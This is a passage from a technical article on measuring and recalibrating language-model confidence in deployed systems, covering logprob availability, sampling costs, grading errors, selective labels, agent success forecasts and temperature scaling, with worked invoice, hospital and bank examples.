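Google announced logprobs for Gemini on its Vertex AI service in a July 2025 guide by Dong, but its newer models do not return them. The table combines a survey by Hsiao with the current instructions in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*.

| Models | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| All Claude models | Never |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes, for up to 20 candidate tokens at each step |
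| Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro | No |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | Yes, for up to 20 |
| o1 and GPT-5 | No |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | Depends on settings, for up to 5 |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | No, because reasoning can't be turned off |

The drop from 20 candidates to 5 affects methods that average over the alternatives, such as the weighted confidence that Merdjanovska and colleagues calculate, because the less likely values are left out. It doesn't change the probability of the token the model chose.

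Most GPT-5 and o-series models don't provide logprobs, which Kensho's *Language Models Struggle With Numeric Calibration* (2025) attributes partly to their hidden reasoning text. A deployer of the GPT-6 family therefore has to choose between reasoning and token probabilities.

A deployer can also lose access to logprobs while a system is running. Users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, report that preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1 returned logprobs one day and an error message the next. Another user, J_Kvt, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* whether this was a fault. An unnamed respondent replied that 3.X models no longer return logprobs and that this was intended. J_Kvt still got them from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google's API reference, *Generate content with the Gemini API*, still describes the settings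 that request logprobs but doesn't list the models that accept them. A deployer should send a test request before designing a measurement that needs logprobs.

A deployer may not notice that logprobs are missing if the service returns no error message. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a service that lets software written for OpenAI's models run on Claude. The service ignores requests for logprobs and leaves the field for them empty. If the invoice company switched models this way and its software treated a missing score as acceptable, every total would go into the books unchecked. Logprobs can also be missing because of the answer's format. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a programmer who wanted logprobs as a confidence signal reports that the list came back empty whenever the model had to answer in a fixed data structure, which an invoice system would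 normally use.

Chauvin and colleagues also made the broadest count of endpoints that return logprobs. They sent a one-letter prompt to all 813 endpoints (each is one model offered by one provider) on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models. Of the 710 that responded, 164 (23%) returned logprobs on request. These included all the available xAI models, the GPT-4.1 series and many open models. The count gives a rarely used endpoint the same weight as a popular one, so it doesn't show what share of deployers can get logprobs. A deployer that runs an open model on its own computers can always read its logprobs.

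### Measuring without token probabilities

A deployer without access to logprobs can't repeat a developer's measurement of token confidence, such as the one OpenAI plotted for GPT-4. The deployer can still measure its own system's calibration, using stated confidence or a consistency score. Hsiao recommends stated confidence for comparisons between models because it works with nearly all of them.

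Repeated sampling works without logprobs too, but it has become less convenient. Anthropic's compatibility service allows only one answer per request, so ten samples take ten requests. Newer Claude models also reject a temperature below 1, and OpenAI tells customers to remove the temperature setting whenever reasoning is on. The deployer then has to accept the provider's degree of randomness. A consistency score measured on an older model at another temperature may not apply to a newer one.

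OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Suppose an invoice and its prompt total 2,000 tokens, and the model writes 500, including its reasoning. Reading the invoice once then costs 2 cents for the input and 2.5 cents for the output.

| Readings per invoice | Cost per invoice | Test on 1,000 invoices | A year's use on 100,000 invoices |
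|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.045 | $45 | $4,500 |
| 2 | $0.09 | $90 | $9,000 |
| 10 | $0.45 | $450 | $45,000 |

The company can easily afford the test. Using the result costs more, because a threshold on a consistency score is useful only if every new invoice gets a score. If a clerk costs $30 an hour and takes a minute per invoice, checking all 100,000 by hand costs $50,000. Taking ten samples per invoice would then save very little, even if no invoice needed a clerk. A cheaper model or different billing would change the calculation. Google can return several answers to one request and charges for the input only once, which at the same token prices would reduce the cost of ten samples to 27 cents. Longer reasoning would raise the cost of every sample.

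Two samples may be enough if the company also asks the model to state its confidence. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* tested this on three open reasoning models and 17 sets of questions. The combined score is the average of the share of samples that give the chosen answer and the mean confidence stated in those samples. The table shows average AUROC.

| Questions | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Combined, 2 samples |
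|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Science and engineering | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities and other subjects | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

The combined score ranked answers better with two samples than either of the others did with eight. The exception was law, where agreement scored 0.668 with eight samples and the combined score reached 0.654 with two. These figures measure only discrimination. If a model states 90% confidence both times, the combined score is 0.95 when the two answers match and 0.70 when they differ, but neither number necessarily equals the share of such answers that are right. The company would have to measure that share on its own graded invoices.

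### A hospital with specialist graders

A hospital can run an open model on its own computers to answer questions about patient records, as in the Finnish study. It then has more of what is needed to measure calibration than any other party in the table: the weights, the token probabilities, the prompt, the records and doctors who can grade the answers.

The scarce resource is the doctors' time. If two specialists each spend three minutes on each of 600 answers, grading takes 60 hours, before they discuss the cases on which they differ. A single grader would halve the cost but could distort the result. Suppose the model gives a group of answers 95% confidence and is right on exactly 95% of them, while the grader misjudges 5% of answers at random. The grader marks as right 95% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones:

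0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

The model is perfectly calibrated but appears overconfident by 4.5 points. A 5% labelling error rate is plausible for difficult records, since even the oncologist in the Finnish study sometimes labelled the same question differently the second time.

The hospital may also lack a statistician who has measured calibration before. An outside evaluator can design the protocol and analyse a file of only scores and grades, so no patient records have to leave the hospital. If the hospital used Claude or GPT-6 Astra instead of an open model, it would lose the token probabilities but could carry out the rest of the plan using the confidence the model states in its answers.

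### A small firm with a vendor's product

A six-person bookkeeping firm that buys software to extract totals from invoices has much less information. The software marks each total "high", "medium" or "low" confidence, but the firm can't see the system prompt, doesn't know which model the vendor uses, and can't find out how the software assigns the labels.

The firm can still measure what matters most to it, which is how often totals marked "high" are right. Its staff check every such total for a month. If 188 of 200 are right, accuracy is 94%, with a 95% interval of roughly 90% to 97%. This isn't strictly calibration, since "high" doesn't correspond to a stated probability. But the firm can compare the result with the error rate it is willing to accept, and it doesn't need the prompt or the token probabilities to do so.

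The firm can't explain a bad result, because it can't edit the prompt to run a paired test. It also can't tell how long a good result will last. If the vendor rewrites the prompt or switches to a cheaper model, the 94% applies only to the old version. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with explanations. A firm that builds on other companies' models can't probe them as it would its own, so it has to assemble its explanation from the ones those companies supply, and the result can become less and less reliable along the chain.

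The firm can ask for contract terms that would supply some of the missing information: notice before the model or prompt changes, the numerical score behind each label, and permission to run old invoices through a new version. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) suggests using contract clauses to supplement the limited documentation that EU law requires model providers to share with companies that build on their models. It also notes that the large providers hold most of the bargaining power. A firm of six bookkeepers is unlikely to negotiate these terms for itself, but it could choose a vendor that offers them to everyone.

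The vendor is better placed to measure calibration, because it knows the prompt and may see corrections from hundreds of customers. But it would have to report separate figures for each kind of document, because an overall average would not reflect the results for a customer whose suppliers send mostly photographs.

### A bank that waits a year

Suppose a bank has a model read each loan application and output the probability that the borrower will make every payment for a year. The bank controls the prompt and stores the applications, but it can't grade a prediction until the year is over.

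By then, the developer may have replaced the model several times. The bank can store each application exactly as the model received it. Once the outcomes are known, it can run the current model on last year's applications and compare the new scores with what happened. This avoids another year's wait, but it tests the new model on last year's borrowers in last year's economy. The new model may also have an unfair advantage if its training data include later events, such as news that a borrower's employer closed.

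Another problem is that the bank sees outcomes only for loans it grants. Suppose 1,000 applicants get a score of 90%. The bank rejects 300 of them under other rules and lends to 700, of whom 658 pay in full.

| | Applicants | Pay in full | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 700 | 658 | 94% |
| Rejected (outcome unknown to the bank) | 300 | 225 | 75% |
| All | 1,000 | 883 | 88.3% |

The bank would conclude from its own data that the model is underconfident by 4 points, although the model is slightly overconfident over all applicants. Without the middle row, the bank knows only that the overall share lies between 65.8% and 95.8%. The 94% is the figure the bank needs as long as its other rules stay in place, but it no longer applies if the bank drops those rules and relies on the model's score.

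Looking at the results early would make the model seem even more cautious. If 14 of the 42 borrowers who default do so in the first six months, the bank would see 98% of its borrowers paying on time at that point. The bank can treat unusually high early defaults as a warning, but it can't use early figures to measure the calibration of the one-year prediction. If the model also reads the applicant's salary from a payslip, an employee can grade that answer the same day, and the bank should measure the model's calibration on these answers separately.

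### Should each deployer measure alone?

All three cases support the view that only the deployer can measure calibration for its own use, since it has the inputs and the outcomes. Kalkar and colleagues similarly argue that the findings of any evaluation should apply only to the version, uses and conditions examined, and should not transfer automatically to another workflow, customer base or group of users. The medical studies support this caution, since the comparison between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 came out differently on exam questions than on ultrasound cases.

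But someone other than the deployer can measure calibration on the deployer's data. Kalkar and colleagues want independent verification organisations, which are licensed bodies of experts, to evaluate AI systems where people use them. One argument for this is that deployers and vendors benefit from a favourable result. A manager who has promised savings from automation may prefer a lenient grading rule, and a vendor wants to sell its product.

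Sharing a test also reduces the grading work, which matters especially for small organisations. Suppose 40 clinics use the same product, and each wants to know to within 3 percentage points how often answers given with 90% confidence are right. Each clinic would need to grade about 385 answers, for a total of 15,400. If the clinics share a test of 2,000 answers, with separate results for each kind of question, and each adds 100 of its own, the total falls to 6,000. Each local sample has a margin of about 6 points, which is too wide for a precise estimate, but it can reveal that a clinic differs greatly from the rest.

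Sharing a calibration result works best when the clinics use the same model, system prompt and confidence score, as customers of one vendor often do. If every clinic writes its own prompt, the shared result won't exactly match the calibration at any of them. The clinics could still share the graded questions and each test its own configuration on them, which would save most of the specialists' time.

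Someone has to pay for the shared test. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) observes that evaluators typically don't earn in proportion to the value their measurements create for others. If one clinic pays for the test and 39 use it, each has a reason to wait for another to pay. A professional association could fund the test by charging them all a fee. That would also keep the vendor from choosing and paying its own examiner, a conflict of interest that Kalkar and colleagues want to avoid.

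Most current third-party work is not meant to measure calibration for a specific use. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, so that the evaluators can examine models before release. This could help evaluators check a developer's own calibration figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that much of what developers know about their training data and internal test results remains undisclosed. But access to a developer's models and test results does not give evaluators the hospital records or bank repayment data they would need to measure calibration in those settings. Kalkar and colleagues criticise plans for verification organisations for focusing on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and neglecting everyday uses.

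Independent measurement isn't worth the expense for every use. Kalkar and colleagues describe a model that both screens job applicants and drafts emails, where only the screening may call for an outside evaluator. The bookkeeping firm can manage with its month of checks. For the 40 clinics, a shared test by an outside body is better, provided each clinic still grades its own 100 answers. Suppose the shared figure is 90% and a clinic finds only 82 of its 100 answers right. Chance alone would produce a result that low about 1% of the time, so the clinic should stop relying on the shared figure until it has graded more of its own cases.

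## Measuring calibration on deployment data

To find out whether the model is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence on the company's own invoices, the invoice company has to collect the model's answers, grade them and compare the grades with the confidence scores. The comparison takes minutes, but collecting and grading can take weeks, and most of the mistakes that spoil the result happen during those two steps.

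### From live invoices to a graded sample

The company should first write down what counts as a correct answer. For invoice totals, it has to decide whether the currency must match, whether the total should include tax, and what the right answer is when the page shows no total. These decisions can affect measured calibration much more than the choice of formula does. In Kim and Kang's experiments, replacing ten-bin ECE with other estimators changed the difference between two confidence scores by at most 0.027.

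The company then draws invoices at random from everything the system processed over, say, a month. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that people keep reviewing ordinary cases as well as flagged and borderline ones. If they review only cases where two automated checks disagree, they will miss the mistakes both checks make. Extra flagged cases are useful for finding faults, but the company should leave them out of the calibration figures or give them less weight, because they aren't a random sample.

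The model version, prompt, settings and threshold should stay the same throughout sampling. If the provider replaces the model partway through, the company should analyse the data from each version separately. Otherwise opposite errors in the two versions can cancel out, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) warns.

The software should save each confidence score when the model produces the answer. A score computed later may differ, because repeated samples vary and token confidence depends on the prompt. Saving the score before grading also prevents anyone from adjusting it after seeing the grade.

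Grading should be blind, because a clerk who sees "1,200, 97% confident" next to the invoice may agree after only a glance at the page. The clerk should type in the total without seeing the model's answer, and software should compare the two. When graders have to read the answer, as with a summary, the company can at least hide the confidence. Existing accounting entries are poor labels, since an unchecked wrong total looks the same as a right one.

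Finally, the company reports accuracy, mean confidence and an interval for each group of invoices that matters to it, such as those above the threshold, photographs, or invoices in a second language. It should choose the groups in advance. With 20 groups and 95% intervals, about one interval will miss the true value by chance, so if one group's result is surprising, the company should grade more invoices from that group before changing anything.

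### How many answers to grade

For a random sample of n answers with accuracy a, the 95% margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n)

With 100 graded answers and 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. Reducing it to 3 points takes about 680 answers. Each group needs its own sample, so five groups with 3-point margins would take about 3,400. Most companies will accept wider margins for most groups and concentrate their labeling on those where a wrong answer has serious consequences.

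Even badly calibrated confidence scores can help in choosing which answers to label. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) grouped GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions by stated confidence, drew answers at random from each group, and weighted each group's accuracy by its share of all answers. They repeated this 5,000 times and compared the estimates with the true accuracy of 80.5%. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.5 points when each group got labels in proportion to its size, and 4.6 points when every group got the same number. A plain random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so proportional sampling needs roughly a fifth fewer labels for the same error.

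Labeling equal numbers of answers from each probability range did badly because many labels went to ranges with few answers. But a reliability diagram needs labels in those ranges too. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), which extracts facts from police crash reports, therefore uses the model's probabilities to select cases for labeling, so that enough come from the middle of the probability scale, where cases are sparse.

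Whatever sampling plan the company uses, it must weight each group by its share of all invoices when it calculates overall accuracy. Suppose it grades 300 accepted totals, of which 255 (85%) are right, and 100 of the others, of which 70 (70%) are right. Of the 400 graded totals, 81% are right. But if 40% of all invoices have accepted totals, overall accuracy is 0.4 × 85% + 0.6 × 70% = 76%.

### Why small samples make ECE look bad

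Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated and its answers fall into ten equal groups, each with an accuracy near 80%. With 200 labels, there are 20 in each group. A group that should have 16 right answers will often have 14 or 18, and its measured accuracy is off by 7 points on average. ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so chance gaps in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. The average result is approximately

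ECE from chance alone ≈ 0.8 × √(a(1 − a) × number of groups / number of labels)

| Labels | Labels per group | Average ECE of a perfectly calibrated model | ECE exceeded 1 time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

If a developer reports an ECE of 0.01 from 10,000 questions and a company finds 0.07 with 200 invoices, the difference does not by itself show that the model is less well calibrated in deployment. A perfectly calibrated model would be expected to produce both results at these sample sizes.

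In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) found the same effect in a million simulated samples of 200 predictions, with scores that imitated a real image classifier. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, and the example above shows why. If every group were overconfident by 10 points, most chance errors would widen some gaps and narrow others, and the average ECE with 200 labels would be 0.11. The average ECE of a perfectly calibrated model would be only about 0.04 lower.

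When scores cluster near 1, equal-width bins can leave most bins nearly empty. Roelofs and colleagues found that putting the same number of answers in each bin reduces the bias. They also propose starting with two bins and adding more only as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. Another way to reduce the bias is to estimate the part of ECE that is due to chance and subtract it. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) found that this helps most with many bins or few samples.

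Equal-size groups can separate answers that have the same verbalized confidence. Merdjanovska and colleagues saw a model state exactly 95% on over half its answers. Ten equal-size groups would split those answers among at least five groups, and ECE would count any chance differences in accuracy between those groups as error. Using one group for each distinct confidence value avoids this.

Smoothed estimators calculate accuracy at a given confidence, such as 0.83, by averaging the outcomes of all answers with nearby scores instead of sorting answers into bins. The closest scores get the most weight. The analyst still has to choose how quickly the weight falls with distance, which has much the same effect as choosing the width of a bin.

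To get a bootstrap interval, the analyst draws 200 answers with replacement from the 200 graded ones, recalculates the figure, and repeats this a few thousand times. The interval is the range covering the middle 95% of the results. If one supplier sent several of the invoices, the analyst should draw suppliers rather than single invoices, because a layout that confuses the model will produce several related errors.

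The bootstrap works well for accuracy, the Brier score and mean confidence minus accuracy. For ECE, the bootstrap interval inherits the estimator's upward bias and may exclude zero even if the model is perfectly calibrated. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that tests based on the ordinary estimator reject well-calibrated models too often. A fairer test uses simulation. The analyst keeps the recorded scores, randomly marks each answer right with a probability equal to its score, and calculates ECE. Repeating this thousands of times gives the range of ECE values that perfect calibration would produce. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) instead derives a formula for the interval, using a version of ECE that squares the gaps.

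Mean confidence minus accuracy doesn't have this upward bias, and it also gives the direction of the error. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) shows why the direction matters. It remeasured the ECE of a model called Laya and got 0.214, close to the 0.213 on the model card. The card's comparison seemed to warn of overconfidence, but the released model was underconfident at every level, with a mean confidence of 55.3% and an accuracy of 76.7%. A deployer who raised the confidence threshold in response to the card would have sent even more correct answers to people for checking.

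### What 400 automatic decisions cost

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases a day and automatically accepts the model's answers in 400 of them, with a mean confidence of 0.94. The deployer expects 400 × 0.06 = 24 errors a day among the accepted answers. If only 85% of those answers are right, there are 60 errors a day.

Whether that is too many errors depends on the costs. Suppose a check costs $2 and finds any error, while a missed error costs $20 to fix. Checking all 400 cases would cost $800 a day. Accepting them all unchecked would cost $480 a day at 94% accuracy (24 errors) but $1,200 at 85% (60 errors). Accepting them unchecked is cheaper only if accuracy is above 90%, so the nine points of overconfidence make the more expensive option look cheaper.

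The deployer therefore needs to know whether the accuracy of accepted cases is above or below 90%. If 170 of 200 graded cases are right, the 95% interval is about 79% to 89%, which only just excludes 90%. If 340 of 400 are right, the interval narrows to about 81% to 88%. Grading 20 randomly chosen accepted cases a day would produce 400 labels in 20 days and cost $40 a day.

ECE over all 1,000 cases would hardly reveal the problem. If the other 600 are perfectly calibrated, the overall ECE is 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.036, which is lower than the ECE usually measured for a perfectly calibrated model with 500 labels.

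### Labels from the wrong cases

The same deployer gets many labels without extra work, because people check the 600 cases below the threshold every day. But none of those labels comes from the 400 accepted cases, which contain all the undetected errors. Statisticians call this selective labelling. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on diagnosing heart patients, connects it to a problem that Begg and Greenes described in 1983. When doctors use symptoms to choose which patients get the definitive test, accuracy among tested patients can differ from accuracy among all patients.

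If a deployer mostly grades cases below the confidence threshold for accepting the model's answers, it will have hardly any graded cases above that threshold. Counting the graded cases at each confidence level makes this easy to spot, and the deployer can fix it by grading a random share of the accepted cases. If it grades 5% of accepted cases and all the others, each graded accepted case has to count 20 times in an overall figure. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) studies systems that decide which AI labels a person should check, using the model's stated confidence as a guide. A deployer with such a system should record each case's chance of being checked, because it needs those chances to calculate the weights later.

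Complaints are a poor substitute for random checks, partly because they arrive late. If suppliers have reported only 10 of the 60 errors after a week, accuracy appears to be 97.5%, and the model looks too cautious, as in the bank's early figures. Apparent accuracy that falls as cases get older is a sign of this delay. The deployer should choose a waiting period and exclude all cases younger than that, including those with early complaints.

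Some outcomes never become known. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies patients whose treatment decisions made it impossible to observe whether they would have recovered. It evaluates predictions against the outcome where it is certain, and against experts' judgments where it is not. Keeping the two sets separate lets readers see how much of a result depends on the experts' opinions.

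Old test questions can cause a different error. If the model saw them and their answers in training, it may be more accurate and more confident on them than on new cases. This can happen with public court rulings or company filings, and with the deployer's own invoices if it fine-tuned the model on them. To check for this, the deployer can compare results on documents from before and after the training cutoff, or change the amounts on 50 old invoices and see whether the model's answers change too. Recent cases from live traffic largely avoid the problem.

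An overall calibration figure can also hide errors on one kind of question. Jev was well calibrated when choosing among options, and Deußer and colleagues found it only slightly underconfident on average over eight sets of yes-or-no questions. But when they asked it separately about each of 28 emotions a text might express, it gave "yes" an average probability of 20.9%, while the right answer was "yes" only 4.1% of the time. A deployer who pooled all these questions could find good calibration on average and still tag far too many texts with emotions they don't express.

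### Errors by the graders

Even careful graders make mistakes, and the simplest way to estimate how often is to have two people grade the same 100 answers independently. If they disagree on 10, and their mistakes are random and independent, each is wrong about 5% of the time. Errors at that rate would make a model that is perfectly calibrated at 95% confidence look overconfident, as in the hospital example.

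Many disagreements come from an unclear rule, such as one that leaves open whether a deposit counts towards the total, and a more precise rule will settle them. A third person can decide the rest. If experts still disagree, the answer may be ambiguous, and the company should report those cases separately instead of dropping them, since such cases will also come up in deployment.

Automatic grading also produces errors. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) used programs to check models' database queries and found 19 tasks with faulty reference answers in the official test set.

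Using a second language model to grade answers can distort measured calibration. Suppose this judge accepts 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If a model is right on 50% of the answers it gives 0.5 confidence, the judge accepts 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 62.5% of them. If the model is right on 94% of the answers it gives 0.94 confidence, the judge accepts only 91%. A perfectly calibrated model therefore appears underconfident at 0.5 and overconfident at 0.94. A lenient judge can also make an overconfident model look better calibrated than it is. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that language models overrated the relevance of search results across all the models and datasets it tested.

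If the judge's error rates are known, one can correct for them:

accuracy = (share accepted − f) / (s − f)

Here s is the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts. In the example, (0.625 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) gives the true 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates s and f from answers that people have also graded, and includes the uncertainty in both estimates in the interval.

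The correction is fragile when s and f are close. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested judges on two models' answers to mathematics and biology questions. For the judge Gemma 4 31B, s − f was 0.64 and 0.67 in mathematics. In biology, it was 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3. Dividing by 0.18 multiplies any error in the numerator by more than five. Mistral Large, a judge from another developer, showed a similar drop on Gemma 3's biology answers, so a judge's preference for its own model family can't fully explain the drop. In one comparison, applying the judge's error rates on one model's answers to the other model's answers reversed which model appeared more accurate. For calibration, people should therefore check the judge separately on high-confidence and low-confidence answers, because a wrong answer given with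 high confidence may well be harder to recognise.

Checking a judge model against human labels can take as many labels as the judge saves. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairs of a judge and a model on text questions. Even under ideal assumptions, the judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only six. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but a judge that accepted every answer would have been right 80.5% of the time. Using Sonnet 5 would have taken four times as many human labels as grading a random sample directly. On questions with images, no pair saved any labels. The questions were multiple-choice, and a judge may be worth more for long answers, because human grading of those costs far more.

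A safer way to use a judge is to have people grade a random sample and the judge grade everything. Suppose people mark 82% of 200 sampled answers correct, while the judge accepts 86% of those 200 and 84% of all 2,000. The sample was probably a little easier than the rest, so the estimate drops from 82% by up to two points, depending on how closely the judge's grades match people's. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) recommends refined versions of this method over the formula above because their estimates vary less.

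### Free text: one grade per claim

A reply to a supplier might state that the total is 1,200, that payment is due on 1 March, and that the company has already paid half. If one of these claims is wrong, it is hard to call the whole reply right or wrong. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) therefore has the model split a long answer into separately checkable claims and give a confidence for each. ECE and the Brier score are then calculated in the same way as before, but over claims instead of whole answers.

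This result is for individual claims and may be a poor guide to whole replies. Suppose each reply contains ten claims, all with a confidence of 0.95, and 95% of such claims are right. If errors are independent, about 60% of the replies have no errors. Grading individual claims also misses omissions, since a reply that leaves out the due date can still consist entirely of correct claims. A company that sends replies automatically should also grade each reply as a whole, using a rule that lists what it must contain.

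Claims from the same reply tend to be right or wrong together, so they carry less information than the same number of claims from separate replies. If 100 replies contain ten claims each and the correlation between grades within a reply is 0.2, the 1,000 claims carry about as much information as 360 independent ones. A bootstrap should therefore resample whole replies rather than individual claims.

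Language models often both split replies into claims and grade those claims. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) used GPT-4o to label the claims in 300 long answers for each of eight subjects. This makes a large test affordable, but any errors in splitting or grading affect the calibration figure. The company should have people check some complete replies to see whether the claims cover everything each reply asserts.

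### Agents: one grade per task

An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as search or a company's accounts software. Suppose an agent has to read an invoice, match it to an order and schedule the payment. It should count as successful only if the right payment is in the system and it changed nothing else, whatever it reports. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) applies this principle to agents in simulated environments. Its software reads the state of the simulation directly, keeps the correct results hidden from the agent, and calculates ECE separately for predictions made before, during and after the task.

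Grading single steps isn't enough to measure calibration on the whole task. If each of the three steps is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the whole task succeeds 86% of the time. The success rate is 95% if all the errors fall on the same badly scanned invoices, and 85% if no two errors fall on the same invoice. With 20 such steps, the independent figure is 36%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 95%. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that even when every step is perfectly calibrated, the product of the step scores may not be calibrated for the task.

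They propose asking the agent after every step how likely it is to succeed at the whole task, and comparing each forecast with the final outcome. They tried this on question answering with a search tool (up to 6 steps) and household chores in a text simulation (up to 50 steps). The table shows mean stated confidence minus the actual success rate.

| Model and task | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|
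| Qwen2.5 32B, search questions | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, search questions | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, household tasks | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, household tasks | +0.30 | +0.83 |

All four models were badly overconfident late in a run, although Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 forecasts. Qwen2.5 32B's ECE over all steps was 0.125, which doesn't show that the error changed direction during runs. The late overconfidence arose partly because long runs are mostly the ones that are going badly. Qwen succeeded in 77% of the runs that took three steps and 13% of those that reached the six-step limit, but its forecasts didn't fall enough to match. Gemini answered more questions correctly than Qwen on the same set but was worse calibrated.

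Lin and colleagues also compare each forecast with a baseline that uses only the number of steps the agent has taken so far. On the household tasks, this baseline had an AUROC of 0.77 for Llama's runs, while Llama's own forecasts had an AUROC of 0.29. These forecasts usually ranked failures above successes, so a company would have predicted outcomes better from the step count. The baseline can't use the run's total length, which is unknown until the run ends. Confidence intervals should be computed by resampling whole runs, because all forecasts in a run share one outcome.

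Other 2026 methods estimate confidence from the record of the run instead of the agent's own forecast. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) uses information from every step because the final action alone leaves out most of what happened. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to break "the agent completed its task" into smaller claims, such as "the bug is gone" and "the change caused no new faults". The second model looks for evidence of each claim in the record and gives the claim a confidence. These confidences are multiplied to give the score for the task. The method costs 4 to 7 cents per run. The table compares its score with two simpler ones, all computed with Qwen3.8 27B.

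| Score | Software repairs: ECE / AUROC | Office workflows: ECE / AUROC | Tasks using supplied skills: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the second model | 0.18 / 0.66 | 0.49 / 0.60 | 0.41 / 0.65 |
| Token probability of the final action | 0.10 / 0.47 | 0.22 / 0.61 | 0.16 / 0.46 |
| Product of the claims' confidences | 0.09 / 0.57 | 0.13 / 0.62 | 0.11 / 0.65 |

On software repairs, the token score has almost the same ECE as the product but ranks runs no better than chance. Its values stay close to the average success rate, much like a constant score. The product is better calibrated than the stated confidence but doesn't rank runs any better. Part of its calibration advantage may therefore arise because multiplying lowers scores that were too high, as in the ultrasound study. King and colleagues report that the advantage remains after temperature scaling, so lowering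 the scores is probably not the only reason for it.

The sample was also small for the tasks using supplied skills, with 219 runs in total. Even with all runs pooled, a perfectly calibrated score would have an ECE of about 0.08 by chance. The ECE of 0.11 is therefore close to what perfect calibration would produce, while 0.41 is clear evidence of miscalibration.

Training can also improve an agent's forecasts of its own success. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model when its confidence at each step matched the outcome of the whole task. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 in simulated household tasks.

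For an agent that makes payments, most of the grading effort should go to forecasts in the first few steps. In Lin and colleagues' household tasks, Qwen3.5 9B made its first mistake about a third of the way through the run on average, and its stated confidence in that step averaged 86%. Only 10% of the runs with a mistake succeeded.

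## Correcting confidence locally and noticing when the correction expires

If the invoice company finds that only 85% of its 90%-confidence totals are right, it can correct the confidence scores without changing the model. Recalibration uses graded answers to find a function that turns each raw score into one that matches observed accuracy. The company then applies this function to every new score, leaving the answers unchanged.

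### Four ways to rescale a score

Temperature scaling is the simplest method. It divides the log-odds of a score p by a number T, the temperature:

p′ = σ(logit(p) / T)

Here logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns log-odds back into a probability. At T = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes about 0.81, because odds of 19 to 1 shrink to their square root, 4.4 to 1. The analyst usually picks the T with the lowest average log loss on graded answers. The log loss for each answer is −ln of the probability given to the actual outcome. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) mentions minimising ECE instead, but log loss is steadier because ECE can jump when a score crosses from one bin to the next.

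If the model gives probabilities to several options, the analyst raises each one to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and divides each result by the sum of the results. Suppose the model gives one of four options a probability of 0.95 and splits the remaining 0.05 equally among the other three. At T = 2, the 0.95 becomes 0.72, but it would become 0.81 if the analyst first combined the other three into a single option. A deployer who uses a published temperature therefore has to apply it the same way the source did.

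No temperature can move a score across 0.5. If answers with 0.6 confidence are right only 40% of the time, the company needs Platt scaling, which adds a second number:

p′ = σ(a × logit(p) + b)

Temperature scaling is the special case where a = 1/T and b = 0. Both methods need scores strictly between 0 and 1, so the analyst has to replace a stated confidence of 100% with something like 99.5%.

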